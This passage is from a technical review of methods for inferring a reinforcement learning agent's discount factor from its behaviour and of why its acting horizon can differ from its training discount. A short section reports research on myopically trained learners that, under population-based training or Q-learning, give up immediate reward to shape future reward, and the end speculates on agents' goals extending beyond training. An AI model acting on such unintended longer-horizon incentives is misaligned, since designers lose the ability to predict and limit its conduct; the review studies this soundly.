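gradient in γ = Σₜ t γᵗ⁻¹ θ·(φ̂ₜ − φ̄ₜ)

The factor tγᵗ⁻¹ is the derivative of γᵗ. If the real agent collects more reward late in its trajectories than the model predicts, the gradient with respect to γ is positive and γ increases. A penalty keeps γ between 0 and 1. The algorithm starts with random values of θ and γ. In each of a fixed number of iterations, it moves both a small step along their gradients and recomputes the predictions.

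In the fork with a 13-step corridor, an agent with γ = 0.95 and α = 0.1 waits 57% of the time. In this model's units, the small reward has a weight of 10 and the large one a weight of 20. If the search has found both weights but has γ at 0.9, the model predicts that the agent waits less than 1% of the time. The gradient is about 41 in γ and about 0.14 in the large reward's weight, so the search increases both. It can stop at γ = 0.95 with a large-reward weight of 20, but γ = 0.9 with a weight of 40.4 fits exactly as well, so the result depends on the starting point.

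Giwa and Lee argue that the log-likelihood is concave when no reward is negative, which would make every point on the straight line between two best solutions equally good. The fork is a counterexample, because its best solutions lie along a curve. Giwa and Lee acknowledge that different parameter values can have the same likelihood, and expect this to be less of a problem when few states have a reward.

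Giwa and Lee motivate the method with a five-state example. An agent with γ = 0.35 starts in S1 and can go to S4 for a reward of 1. S5 has a reward of 10, but the route to it passes through S2, which has a reward of −8. The agent goes to S4. Giwa and Lee then run the older maximum entropy method with an assumed γ of 0.9. It learns a reward of −0.1 for S4, 9.9 for S5 and 0.5 for S2, and the resulting policy goes to S2 instead.

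They attribute this error to the wrong γ, but it was avoidable even at that γ. If each action is numbered after the state it leads to, as their list of optimal actions suggests, the long route is worth −8 + 10γ² and S4 is worth 1. An agent with the true rewards would therefore choose S4 at any γ below about 0.949, including the assumed 0.9. The true rewards would thus have reproduced the behaviour, but the older algorithm chose a different reward. The example also doesn't test whether the new method can recover the γ of 0.35.

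The recovery tests use three small environments. The first is a 5 × 5 grid where moves succeed 70% of the time. The second is Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, with positions and speeds grouped into 400 states. The third is Object-World, a 121-state grid where the reward depends on distances to coloured objects. In the 5 × 5 grid, the estimates of γ were generally within 0.02 of the true value when few states had rewards and within 0.03 when many did. With a true γ of 0.8 and many rewarded states, the estimate was 0.79 from 150 trajectories and 0.80 from 240. In Object-World, the method estimated 0.45 for a true γ of 0.45 and 0.89 for a true γ of 0.88, and the errors were within 0.02 overall.

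These errors look very small, perhaps too small to come from the data alone. Giwa and Lee say they sampled the trajectories from the agent's optimal policy. If that policy always takes the best action, an agent with γ = 0.79 will often produce exactly the same data as one with γ = 0.80. Some of the accuracy would then have to come from something else, such as the starting values or when the search stops. Giwa and Lee also show only a few runs, for brevity, and do not determine to what extent the data identify the parameters.

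Because the reward is linear in the features, states with the same features must have the same reward. The features therefore impose many exclusion restrictions. If they are correct and far fewer than the states, they can rule out rewards that would let a different γ explain the same behavior. With one feature per state, they rule out very little. If the features omit something the agent cares about, the algorithm can compensate by changing its estimate of γ.

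The algorithm has to predict how often the agent visits every state at every step, and repeat this after each update, so it would need more computation in larger worlds than these small ones. The formula for p(τ) also omits the transition probabilities, so in a grid where moves fail 30% of the time, it partly attributes lucky outcomes to the agent's choices.

### Several agents that share a reward

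Another way to limit the reward is to require that it explain several agents at once. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, assume that the agents share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. Their example is intensive care, where doctors who share a goal may differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator. Their method takes the transition probabilities and each agent's policy as input, and returns one shared reward function and a discount factor for each agent.

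For softmax agents, a guess at the discount factors turns the problem into linear equations. Agent j, in state s with action a, must satisfy

α log πⱼ(a|s) = E[r(s′)] + γⱼE[Vⱼ(s′)] − Vⱼ(s)

With n states, k actions and m agents, there are mnk equations and (m+1)n unknowns, which are the n rewards and each agent's n values. Three agents in an environment with 100 states and four actions give 1,200 equations for 400 unknowns. A fourth agent would add 400 equations but only 100 unknowns.

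The rank condition tests whether a solution exists by comparing the rank of the coefficient matrix (the number of linearly independent rows) with its rank after the left-hand sides are added as an extra column. If the column raises the rank, the equations contradict each other and no shared reward fits the guessed discount factors. If the rank stays at (m+1)n − 1, exactly one reward fits, apart from an added constant. That reward can still be wrong, because an incorrect set of discount factors may also pass the test. When the discount factors are known, the same kind of condition determines whether an observer can recover the reward.

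Yao and colleagues build two algorithms that both search on two levels. The outer level proposes a discount factor for each agent, and the inner level finds the best reward for those discount factors and returns a score. The outer level then chooses its next proposal by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick promising values. In the toy domain described below, this took at most 100 rounds, whereas a grid search in steps of 0.01 would have to try about a million combinations for three agents.

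The first algorithm is for agents that plan exactly. At fixed discount factors the Q-values are linear in the reward, so linear programming can solve the inner problem of finding the reward. Yao and colleagues first find the states and actions where the agents' preferences can be made strict. They then maximise the smallest margin by which a chosen action beats an alternative among them, minus a penalty for large rewards. In one test, maximising the total margin instead gave two different agents the same discount factor of 1, at which the learned reward could not distinguish their policies.

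The second algorithm is for softmax agents. Its inner level searches for a reward that makes each agent's discounted state visit counts match those in its recorded trajectories. If the mismatch is small enough, the score is the agents' total discounted entropy. Otherwise, the score is minus the size of the mismatch.

The standard likelihood objective in this branch of inverse reinforcement learning multiplies the log-probability of the action at step t by γᵗ. This is harmless when γ is known, but when the reward and the discount factors are estimated together, the search can improve its score by lowering γ, which gives later actions less weight. For example, if an agent chooses between two equivalent actions at every step by tossing a fair coin, every γ reproduces its policy exactly, but the objective is −0.69/(1−γ), which is −6.9 at γ = 0.9 and −1.4 at γ = 0.5. Yao and colleagues prove that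 a solution that reproduces every agent's policy need not be a maximum of this objective.

The discounted weights cause the problem, not the use of likelihood itself. If every recorded action counts equally, no solution can score higher than one that reproduces the true policies, though others may score equally well. Giwa and Lee's likelihood also avoids the problem, by scoring each trajectory as a whole.

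The tests use three domains with three agents each. In the toy domain, the agent chooses once between going straight to a final state and trying to pass through one of two other states, which brings extra reward but is more likely to fail. The big-small domain, from Ankile and colleagues, offers a choice between a small nearby reward and a large distant one. In the cliff domain, the agent can take a risky path along an edge to reach a large reward. Yao and colleagues applied the rank condition to every combination of discount factors on the 0.01 grid. In all three domains, only the true combination passed.

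With two agents in the toy domain, every pair of different discount factors passed, and each pair had exactly one reward. Yao and colleagues tested these rewards on new tasks with random transition probabilities and discount factors. About 40% of the rewards did badly, losing on average more than half the attainable value.

The result for three agents is weaker than it looks, because the test requires an exact solution and can miss discount factors that fit exactly but lie between grid points, as they do in the toy domain. The choice of action there matters only in the starting state, since every action in the other states leads to the final state. An agent's γ therefore affects its behaviour only through the value of failing to leave the start, r(s₀) + γV(s₀), compared with the value of reaching the end. We can raise r(s₀) slightly and adjust each agent's γ to cancel the change, which leaves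 all three policies as they were. A continuous family of discount factors therefore fits as well as the true ones, and adding a fourth agent would not help. In larger environments, a similar adjustment works only if the agents' value functions have the same pattern across states, up to scale and an added constant. That seems unlikely in the other two domains, so the discount factors there may really be identifiable.

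The two algorithms' estimates are much less accurate than one would expect from the grid result. For exact planners, the correct answer is a range of γ values.

| Domain | True ranges, exact planners | Linear programming | True values, softmax agents | Entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0–0.43, 0.43–0.87, 0.87–1 | 0, 0.35, 1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 |
| Big-small | 0–0.20, 0.20–0.68, 0.87–1 | 0.38, 0.74, 1 | 0.1, 0.45, 0.9 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 |
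| Cliff | 0.06–0.28, 0.28–0.52, 0.52–0.95 | 0.04, 0.44, 0.84 | 0, 0.2, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 |

(Yao and colleagues give the lowest true value for the softmax agents in the big-small domain as 0.1 in one place and 0 in another.)

Both methods rank the agents correctly by patience in every domain, but their estimates of the discount factor are poor. Four of the nine linear-programming estimates fall outside the range of discount factors that would produce the agent's policy under the true reward. The entropy method estimates 0.98 for an agent with γ = 0.95, which implies a horizon of 50 steps instead of 20.

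None of the entropy method's discount factor estimates is below the true value, probably because of the scoring rule. Once a proposal's mismatch is within the tolerance, its score is the total discounted entropy, which grows with γ for a given policy. The search therefore favours higher discount factors among those proposals. In the toy domain, the method also learned the wrong reward for the starting state, as one would expect if r(s₀) and the discount factors can compensate for each other.

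Most of the learned rewards nevertheless worked well on new tasks. The average loss was 4% or less in every case except the entropy method in the toy domain, where it was 21%. Linear programming's loss in the toy domain was only 0.9%, even though it estimated the middle agent's γ as 0.35, below the lowest value consistent with that agent's behaviour. A reward that transfers well is therefore poor evidence that the γ learned with it is right.

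To apply this method to a trained system, an observer would need several agents that differ only in how they discount. Training with different values of γ might produce such agents, but they could also learn different goals, and the algorithm would then treat differences in goals as differences in discounting. Yao and colleagues leave for future work the case where goals and discounting both vary.

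### Choosing γ by how well it predicts

Xu and colleagues treat γ as a setting to tune. The observer supplies the transition probabilities and N state-action pairs from one expert. The procedure is ordinary cross-validation:

1. Put 80% of the pairs in a training set and hold back the other 20%.
2. Draw 20 candidate values of γ.
3. For each candidate, learn a reward from the training set and compute the best policy for that reward and γ.
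4. Count the held-back states where this policy and the expert choose different actions, and keep the candidate with the fewest errors.

Their theorem explains why the winner might differ from the expert's own discount factor. Let γ₀ be the expert's value, γ̂ the candidate and R_max the largest possible reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value lost by following the learned policy instead of the expert's is at most

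2R_max/(1−γ̂)² · √[log(n|Π|/2δ)/(2N)] + R_max(γ₀−γ̂)/[(1−γ₀)(1−γ̂)]

Here n is the number of states and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ̂. The first term is the loss from learning the reward from limited data. It shrinks as N grows but increases with γ̂, because a longer horizon magnifies errors in the reward and allows more policies to be optimal. The second term is the loss from planning with too short a horizon, and it is zero when γ̂ = γ₀. With little data, the sum can be smaller when γ̂ is below γ₀ than when they are equal.

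The bound is too loose to predict which γ̂ will work best. With γ₀ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, no policy's loss can exceed 100, but the bound's second term alone is 90 at γ̂ = 0.9, and its first term is 20,000 times the square root at γ̂ = 0.99. The claim that |Π| grows with γ̂ also requires the strong condition that all the candidate rewards agree on which action gives the highest immediate reward in each state. With unrestricted rewards, any policy can be optimal at every γ, so lowering γ̂ would not reduce the number of policies.

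The experiments provide better evidence. Xu and colleagues used two grids where a few goals carry rewards, one with 100 states and one with 225, and two versions of Object-World, one with a linear reward and one with a nonlinear one. The expert had γ = 0.99 throughout. They generated ten environments for each task and tested two standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, one based on linear programming and one on maximum entropy. (For the second, they varied the number of steps in the horizon instead of γ.)

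In all four tasks and with every amount of data, the best horizon was shorter than the expert's. When data were limited, errors typically fell at first as γ rose, then climbed steeply. Cross-validation chose values of γ that did about as well as those chosen by an oracle that could check every state, and clearly better than the true value of 0.99.

The candidate discount factors all came from between 0 and 0.99, so none could exceed the expert's true value of 0.99. The largest of 20 uniform draws from that range averages about 0.94, which corresponds to a horizon of 17 or 18 steps, compared with the expert's 100. Xu and colleagues also tested 0.99 for comparison, so the limited range doesn't undermine their finding that a lower value can predict better than the true one. But the experiments could not have shown that a value above 0.99 predicts even better.

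The selected γ also changed with the amount of data. It was high when there were very few examples, because a long horizon helps predict the expert's actions in nearby states that the data don't cover. It dropped with a moderate amount of data, where overfitting was the bigger problem, and rose again as data became plentiful. The expert was the same throughout, so the selected γ is not a reliable estimate of the expert's discount factor.

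### Predictive and descriptive estimates

These algorithms' estimates of γ can be predictive or descriptive. A predictive estimate is the γ that helps a particular algorithm forecast the agent's choices from a particular amount of data. A descriptive estimate is meant to measure how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. As data increases, a descriptive estimate should settle on one value, which should not depend on the learning algorithm and should still hold when the delays in the environment change.

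An estimate of γ chosen for predictive accuracy may not converge to a single value. With dense data, Xu and colleagues' linear-programming method made few errors even at low values of γ, because it could match the expert's action in each state. Cross-validation can then barely distinguish a horizon of two steps from one of a hundred. This doesn't matter for imitating the expert in the same environment, but it matters a lot for predicting whether the expert would accept a loss now for a benefit 50 steps later.

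| Method | What the observer must have | What the search optimises | What to call the resulting γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giwa and Lee | One agent, transition probabilities, the right features | Likelihood of whole trajectories | A descriptive estimate, if the features rule out other explanations |
| Yao and colleagues, linear programming | Several exact planners with one reward | The smallest margin in favour of the agents' actions | A ranking of the agents by patience |
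| Yao and colleagues, entropy method | Several softmax agents with one reward | Entropy, among proposals that match the record | A ranking, with values that tend to be too high |
| Xu and colleagues | One expert, held-back choices | Errors on the held-back choices | A setting that predicts well |

Giwa and Lee's estimate comes closest to the effective discount factor because it uses a stated model of choice and a reward from a stated family. If the reward is right, an estimate that correctly describes the agent should also predict well, so cross-validation can help expose a bad estimate. But the γ that cross-validation selects may not describe the agent, because the algorithm could change the reward along with γ.

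### Recent work and deep reinforcement learning

Two more recent papers study how far ahead an agent looks but do not estimate γ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) fixes γ at 0.99 and infers a planning depth that can vary between states. The method learns one reward, trains a separate policy for each of several depths, and estimates each policy's weight in each state. The researchers tested it on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. It correctly predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method.

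Each policy adds up explicit rewards for a set number of steps, its depth, but it also uses a learned estimate of the value beyond them. A policy with a depth of ten steps can therefore still respond to a reward at step 30, so this depth isn't a horizon in the sense of 1/(1−γ). A mixture of policies is more flexible than a single one, so its better predictions don't by themselves prove that people's foresight varies.

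In *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025) measure foresight by blocking a later action and recording how much less likely an earlier action becomes. In one maze, the agent makes a detour to pick up a key that opens a door on a shorter route. When they block the door, the agent no longer fetches the key. Its first two moves, which take it towards the key, depend on its ninth, which takes it through the door, so it must be looking at least that far ahead.

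If the observer knows the rewards, such a link also puts a lower bound on γ. In Hüyük and Doshi-Velez's smallest example, the agent makes two choices. It can take a reward of 1 each time, or take 0.5 first to get 2.5 on the second choice. The example uses no discounting, but a discounting agent would take the 0.5 only if 0.5 + 2.5γ exceeds 1 + γ, which requires γ to be above 1/3.

The method needs an agent that replans when it learns about the block. The maze agents do, because an algorithm recomputes their policy for each version of the maze. A trained neural network with fixed weights would keep going for the key unless it could observe that the door was blocked and had learned what that meant. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez remark that the horizon of a planner based on reinforcement learning could be read directly from its discount factor. For a trained agent, however, that factor is only the discount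 used in training.

A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that estimated γ from a deep reinforcement learning agent's behaviour and compared the result with a known training discount. The closest case among the methods above is Giwa and Lee's Mountain Car agent, which learned by trial and error but stored its values in a table of 400 states instead of a neural network. Yao and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues, used experts that solved their decision problems directly, so their tests measure how well an algorithm can recover an ideal planner's settings from its choices. To test the same algorithms on trained networks, researchers could train one architecture at several values of γ, with the same reward and environment, and check whether the estimates rise with the training discount.

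## Why an agent's acting horizon can differ from its training discount

Even a perfect estimate of an agent's discount factor may differ from its training discount. Some differences disappear once the observer uses the right units and describes the environment correctly. Others arise because the agent learned to act on a shorter or longer horizon than the discount in its training code implies.

### Steps, frames and seconds

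The training discount applies once per decision, however long the chosen action lasts. Video-game experiments often repeat each action for four frames, so a γ of 0.99 per action is 0.99^(1/4), or about 0.9975, per frame. Both values give the same horizon of 100 actions, or about 400 frames. An observer who fits γ to a frame-by-frame recording should get about 0.9975, and would be wrong to conclude that the agent looks four times as far ahead as its training discount implies.

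*Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* deals with this problem by fixing the horizon in physical time. In the simulated engine, detonation waves travel round a ring-shaped chamber, and a controller adjusts the fuel injection pressure to change the number of waves. The researchers varied the time between decisions and set

γ = 1 − (time between decisions) / (desired horizon)

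Some controllers adjusted the pressure separately in 16 segments of the ring, while another used one pressure throughout.

| Controller | Time between decisions | Training discount | Horizon in decisions | Horizon in time units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmented, fastest | 0.25 | 0.975 | 40 | 10 |
| Segmented, slowest | 8 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 10 |
| Uniform | 10 | 0.9 | 10 | 100 |

The uniform controller has a lower γ than the fastest segmented one, but its horizon is ten times as long. The segmented controllers trained better with a fixed physical horizon than with a fixed γ.

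The formula keeps the horizon, 1/(1−γ), constant in physical time, but not the whole discount curve. The fastest segmented controller gives a reward 8 time units away a weight of 0.975³², or 0.44, while the slowest gives it 0.2. To match the fastest controller's curve, the slowest would need a γ of exp(−8/10), or 0.45. An observer comparing agents that act at different speeds should therefore compare both their horizons and the weights they give rewards at the same physical delays.

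### Episodes that may end at any moment

A chance that the episode will end has the same effect as the agent's belief that it might lose a reward in the corridor. With γ = 0.99 and a 2% chance of termination per step, each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702, which shortens the horizon from 100 steps to about 34. At the fork, the agent would wait at most 22 steps, rather than 68, for a reward of 2.

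*Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Thomas, 2012; revised 2014) describes a standard way to turn a discounted problem into an undiscounted one by ending the trajectory with probability 1 − γ after every step. The average undiscounted return of the shortened trajectories equals the discounted return of the full ones.

An observer who includes the 2% risk in the transition probabilities will estimate a discount factor of 0.99, and one who leaves it out will estimate 0.9702. If the risk exists only in training, an agent that moves to a safe environment may keep acting as if the risk were still present, so an observer who models the new environment correctly may still estimate about 0.97.

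### Time limits that training treats as endings

Many training programs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps and start a new one, to give the agent more varied experience. If the task itself would have continued, the learning algorithm needs to account for the rewards the agent would have received later. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes the common mistake of leaving these rewards out.

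Training normally moves a learned value function (a critic) towards r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. When an episode truly ends, there is no future reward, so the target is just r. Many programs also use r as the target when a time limit cuts an episode short. If the agent cannot observe the time remaining, the critic receives both targets for the same state and learns a mixture of them.

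If the time limit is T steps and is equally likely to fall on any visit to a state, the mixture has the same effect as adding a 1/T chance of termination. With γ = 0.99 and a 200-step limit, the agent learns as if γ were 0.985, which gives a horizon of 67 steps. The actual chance of termination depends on the agent's behaviour. Pardo and colleagues note that the termination rate in the starting state is 1/T for an agent that stays there for the whole episode and zero for one that leaves at once and never returns.

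The effect appears in a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move costs 1, and episodes last at most three steps. Away from the goals, the learner uses the next cell's value on only two thirds of its moves, so future value is multiplied by 0.99 × 2/3 = 0.66 per step, equivalent to a horizon of about three steps. The trained agent goes to the nearest goal. When the algorithm also uses r + γV(s′) at time limits, the agent learns to go to the 50 instead, although episodes still last at most three steps.

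The same correction helped PPO control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After training on 200-step episodes with γ = 0.99, the agent could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. It didn't need a million-step horizon to do this. A fall at any point would soon reduce its reward, so even an agent that looks 100 steps ahead has reason to stay upright indefinitely. How long an agent keeps up a behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how far ahead it looks.

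In other tasks, the time limit is part of the problem and the agent should observe the time remaining. Its horizon then shrinks as time runs out. In another of Pardo and colleagues' tasks, a car waits in a queue nine slots from an exit, and only reaching the exit brings a reward. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one slot half the time. Overtaking succeeds 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. Suppose the car stays where it is the remaining 10% of the time. With no deadline, overtaking is better only for γ below 0.857. An agent that observes the time remaining will overtake at any γ if it would otherwise run out of time. An observer who overlooked the deadline would infer a horizon of at most seven steps from those choices, and a longer one from the same agent's choices earlier in the episode.

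The Hopper agent shows a similar change when it can observe how much of a 300-step episode remains. Near the end, it throws itself forward to gain distance, because falling will no longer reduce its return. Fitting one constant γ to the whole trajectory would average over two quite different ways of acting.

### A discount on rewards but not on states

Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, adjust a policy's parameters directly. Let ∇ log π(a|s) be the direction of change in the parameters that makes action a more likely in state s. For the discounted return from the start of an episode, the correct update is the average of

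Σₜ γᵗ Q(sₜ,aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

γ enters this formula twice. Inside Q, it reduces the weight of rewards that come long after a choice. The outer factor γᵗ reduces the weight of choices made late in the episode, since they matter less to the return as measured from the start. At γ = 0.99, a choice at step 300 has an outer weight of about 0.05.

Policy-gradient code commonly keeps the discount inside Q but leaves out the outer factor γᵗ. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) reviewed all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library and the papers that introduced them. All eight algorithms left out γᵗ, and only one of the papers drew attention to this.

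If each state has its own parameters, leaving γᵗ out of the update should not affect an agent's horizon. The Q-values still discount later rewards, and γᵗ changes only how quickly the agent learns in each state. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that in this case the usual update, which omits γᵗ, still reaches the best possible discounted return. The proof assumes that updates are exact and that an episode can start in any non-terminal state. Either version of the update can converge faster, depending on how often the best policy visits each state early and late in an episode.

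The omission can change the outcome when states share parameters, as they do in a neural network. Thomas gives a simple example. A marker moves from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, regardless of what the agent does. At each step, the agent names a number and loses the squared distance between it and the marker, but it has to name the same number throughout, apart from some random variation. The best number is a compromise between the early and late positions:

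| γ | Best number |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 |
| 0.995 | 0.453 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 |

Algorithms with the outer factor found the lower numbers when γ was lower. Those without it settled near 0.5 at all three values of γ. An observer who knew the reward and the one-number restriction would estimate a γ close to 1, even for an agent trained with γ = 0.5.

Thomas argued that algorithms without the outer factor come closer to maximising average reward over time, and proved that some of them do so under a restrictive condition. Nota and Thomas showed that in episodic tasks the usual update need not follow the gradient of any objective. In their example, the agent earns a reward of 1 only if it makes the right choice at two steps in a row, with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The update to each choice's parameter is a factor that depends only on that parameter, multiplied by γp₂ for the first choice and p₁ for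 the second. If the update were the gradient of an objective, the first multiplier would have to change with p₂ at the same rate as the second changes with p₁, but these rates are γ and 1.

Nota and Thomas also show that the update instead adds up the changes that would raise each state's own discounted value, giving the starting state a weight of 1 and each later visit a weight of 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 and over 1,000 steps, the later visits have a total weight of about 10, so they outweigh the starting state. The sum also ignores the policy's effect on which states the agent visits, as *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) also points out.

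This can lead to very bad results. In another of Nota and Thomas's examples, the agent must use the same action probabilities in every state and trains with γ = 0. Always choosing the first action gives rewards of 1, −2 and 100, while always choosing the second gives −1, 2 and −100. The first action is better both for a myopic agent, which counts only the first reward, and for a far-sighted one. But the update counts the second step as much as the first, and the second action is better there by twice as much as it is worse at the first step, so the agent learns to always choose the second action. No γ explains this behaviour, because the choice at the first step affects only the immediate reward, so an exact planner would pick the first action there whatever its discount factor.

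Nota and Thomas's proof covers one form of the update. PPO also limits how far the policy moves on each batch, and the proof does not show that PPO fails in the same way. Wang and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, the mismatch between the two update directions shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ as γ approaches 1, so it should matter less at γ = 0.999 than at 0.9.

Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested the effect on PPO. They used 12 tasks, each pairing one of two simulated robots with a discount factor, and averaged 30 runs of each method. Standard PPO beat a version with the outer factor restored in 8 of the 12 tasks, even when they measured the discounted return. They attribute this mainly to standard PPO learning better internal representations. The outer factor gives almost no weight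 to data from late in an episode, although a network can still learn useful representations from it.

To test this explanation, they trained a network with two outputs. One controlled the robot and learned with the outer factor, while the other had no control and learned from the late data that the factor would otherwise suppress. This network outperformed the version with the factor alone in all 8 tasks and roughly matched standard PPO in 5. The late data therefore helped even when it could affect the policy only through the layers the two outputs shared.

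Zhang and colleagues then reversed the sign of every reward once γᵗ fell below 0.05, which at γ = 0.95 happens at step 59. Rewards after that point hardly affect the discounted return from the start, but standard PPO still learned from them at full weight. It did much worse than the version with the outer factor in 10 of the 12 tasks. A simpler explanation for this result is that the same network had to serve two opposite goals, but an observer might think that the agent was giving up early reward because it valued distant rewards.

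Restoring γᵗ therefore does not always help. *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) proposes collecting data in the usual way and multiplying each update by a learned correction that accounts for how much weight discounting gives that state. This wastes less data than shrinking the weight of all late data towards zero.

### When generalized advantage estimation shortens credit

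Many implementations of PPO estimate advantages with a method called generalized advantage estimation, which has a parameter λ between 0 and 1. It starts from the surprise at each step, meaning how much better things turned out than the critic predicted:

δₜ = r(sₜ,aₜ) + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The advantage of the action at step 0 is then estimated as

δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, each weight is 0.9405 times the previous one. This decay gives a horizon of 1/(1 − 0.9405), or about 17 steps, but whether the agent's horizon is the same depends on the critic.

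If the critic is exact, λ doesn't shorten the horizon. A good action leads to a state with a higher value, so its whole benefit shows up in δ₀, however distant the reward. The later surprises average zero, so the average estimate is the true advantage at every λ. If the critic predicts zero everywhere, each surprise is that step's reward, so the estimate is the return with a discount factor of 0.9405.

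The fork shows what happens in between. Suppose the critic has learned a fraction c of the correct value of every corridor state. The surprises inside the corridor are zero until the large reward arrives, when the remaining fraction 1 − c comes as a surprise. The reward's total weight in the decision to enter a corridor of n steps is

c × 0.99ⁿ + (1 − c) × 0.9405ⁿ

This is the same kind of mixture that mismatched shaping produces. If the policy learns to choose whichever action has the higher estimated advantage, it waits as follows for a reward of 2:

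| Fraction c the critic has learned | Longest wait | Estimated 1/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 59 | 86 |
| 1 | 68 | 99 |

A critic that has learned 90% of the value shortens the horizon only moderately. The effect should fade as the critic improves with training, but it can become permanent if a poor critic leads the agent to take the small reward early on. The agent then stops entering the corridor, so the critic gets no more data from it.

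With λ = 1, the critic's errors cancel and the weight is 0.99ⁿ for any c, but the estimates are noisier. Zhang and colleagues left generalized advantage estimation out of their experiments because λ and γ have similar effects. For the same reason, an observer who reads γ from the training code should also check λ and how accurate the critic was.

### Selection outside the learning algorithm

The training discount applies within a single learning run. Developers usually train many agents and keep the best, and this selection can favour a longer horizon. Zhang and colleagues note that the comparison usually uses the undiscounted return. It can therefore favour agents that give up reward now for more reward 200 steps later, although an update with γ = 0.9 would give the later reward almost no weight.

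A small game shows how selection can affect even agents with γ = 0. At each step, an agent can grab a reward of 1 or hold back. If it held back on the previous step, it also receives 2. An agent with γ = 0 should always grab, which earns 1 per step. An agent that always holds back earns nothing on the first step and 2 on every later one. Over 100 steps the totals are 100 and 198, so a developer who copies the higher-scoring agent will copy the one that holds back. An exact planner would hold back only if 2γ were at least 1. An observer who assumed exact planning would conclude that γ was at least 0.5, though every agent was trained with γ = 0.

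David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied games of this kind in 2020, using learners with γ = 0. In these games, an action that lowered the current reward raised the next one. Some of the learners also went through population-based training, an outer loop that repeatedly replaces weaker learners with copies of stronger ones, and these learners sometimes chose the action that raised the next reward. Some learners that used Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values, also chose it without any outer loop.

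The researchers attributed the non-myopic behavior to an incentive to influence the future that had been in the environment all along. A myopic learning rule normally hides this incentive, but an outer loop that compares results over several steps can reveal it. As a remedy, they moved learners between copies of the environment, so that the later benefit of giving up immediate reward went to a different learner. The learners then went back to acting myopically.

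The Q-learning result shows that setting γ to zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour, even without selection. In the game above, suppose the learner cannot see its previous action and keeps a running average of the reward for each option. A long run of grabbing brings the average for grabbing down to 1, while a long run of holding back brings the other average up to 2. The learner can then prefer to hold back, because it credits the current action with a reward that the previous action produced. An occasional grab after holding back gives a reward of 3, which raises the average for grabbing, so the preference may not last, but the learner can keep returning to it.

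### Training without a discount

If every episode ends, designers can set γ to 1. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) compared γ = 1 with lower values in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*. Their agents adjusted the population size of a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, while it solved a puzzle made of bits. A good policy took about 67 steps to solve a 50-bit puzzle and 150 to solve a 100-bit one, so the larger puzzle took longer than the 100-step horizon of γ = 0.99.

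On 300-bit puzzles, agents trained with a form of deep Q-learning had an average run time per bit of 8.6 at γ = 0.99 and 6.0 at γ = 1, compared with about 6.3 for a policy derived from theory. When the researchers subtracted a suitable constant from the reward at every step, the averages were 6.0 at γ = 0.99 and 6.3 at γ = 1. They attribute the constant's benefit to better exploration. An agent trained with γ = 0.99 can therefore perform as well on a long task as one trained with no discount, so good performance on such tasks is weak evidence of a high training discount factor.

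Training language models to reason also often uses no discount, as in two methods published in 2025. DeepSeek trained its R1 model by sampling several answers to the same question and comparing each answer's score with the group's average. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer received the same credit, however far it was from the end. Jingcheng Hu and colleagues trained Open-Reasoner-Zero with PPO and set both γ and λ to 1. In both cases, an episode was one prompt and the model's response to it.

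The reason is the length of the responses. If γ were 0.999 per token, the final reward would have a weight of about 0.00005 at the first token of a 10,000-token solution. Even with γ = 0.9999, the weight would be only 0.37. λ also matters. With γ = 1, λ = 0.95 and a critic that has learned nothing, a token 100 places before the end would receive only 0.6% of the credit for the final reward.

For an agent that uses tools, the discount factor again depends on the unit of time. If a turn consists of 1,000 tokens, as it might, a discount of 0.999 per token is about 0.37 per turn. An observer who records only turns would then report a horizon of less than two turns, while one who records tokens would report 1,000 tokens. With γ = 1, the choice of unit makes no difference.

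At γ = 1, the formula 1/(1−γ) gives an infinite horizon, but training counts no reward after the episode ends, so in that sense the horizon is one episode. Suppose a coding agent can spend its last 500 tokens writing notes that would help with the next task. If the reward depends only on the current task, training doesn't encourage the agent to write the notes. It doesn't discourage them either if writing them doesn't lower the reward.

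One coding agent might care only about passing the current tests, while another wants the software to work well for a year. If they write the same code during training, they receive the same rewards and the same updates. With γ set to 1, a reward at the end of the task counts as much as one at the beginning. But this setting doesn't determine whether either agent cares about next week, which depends on how its learned goals extend to situations that training never rewarded.

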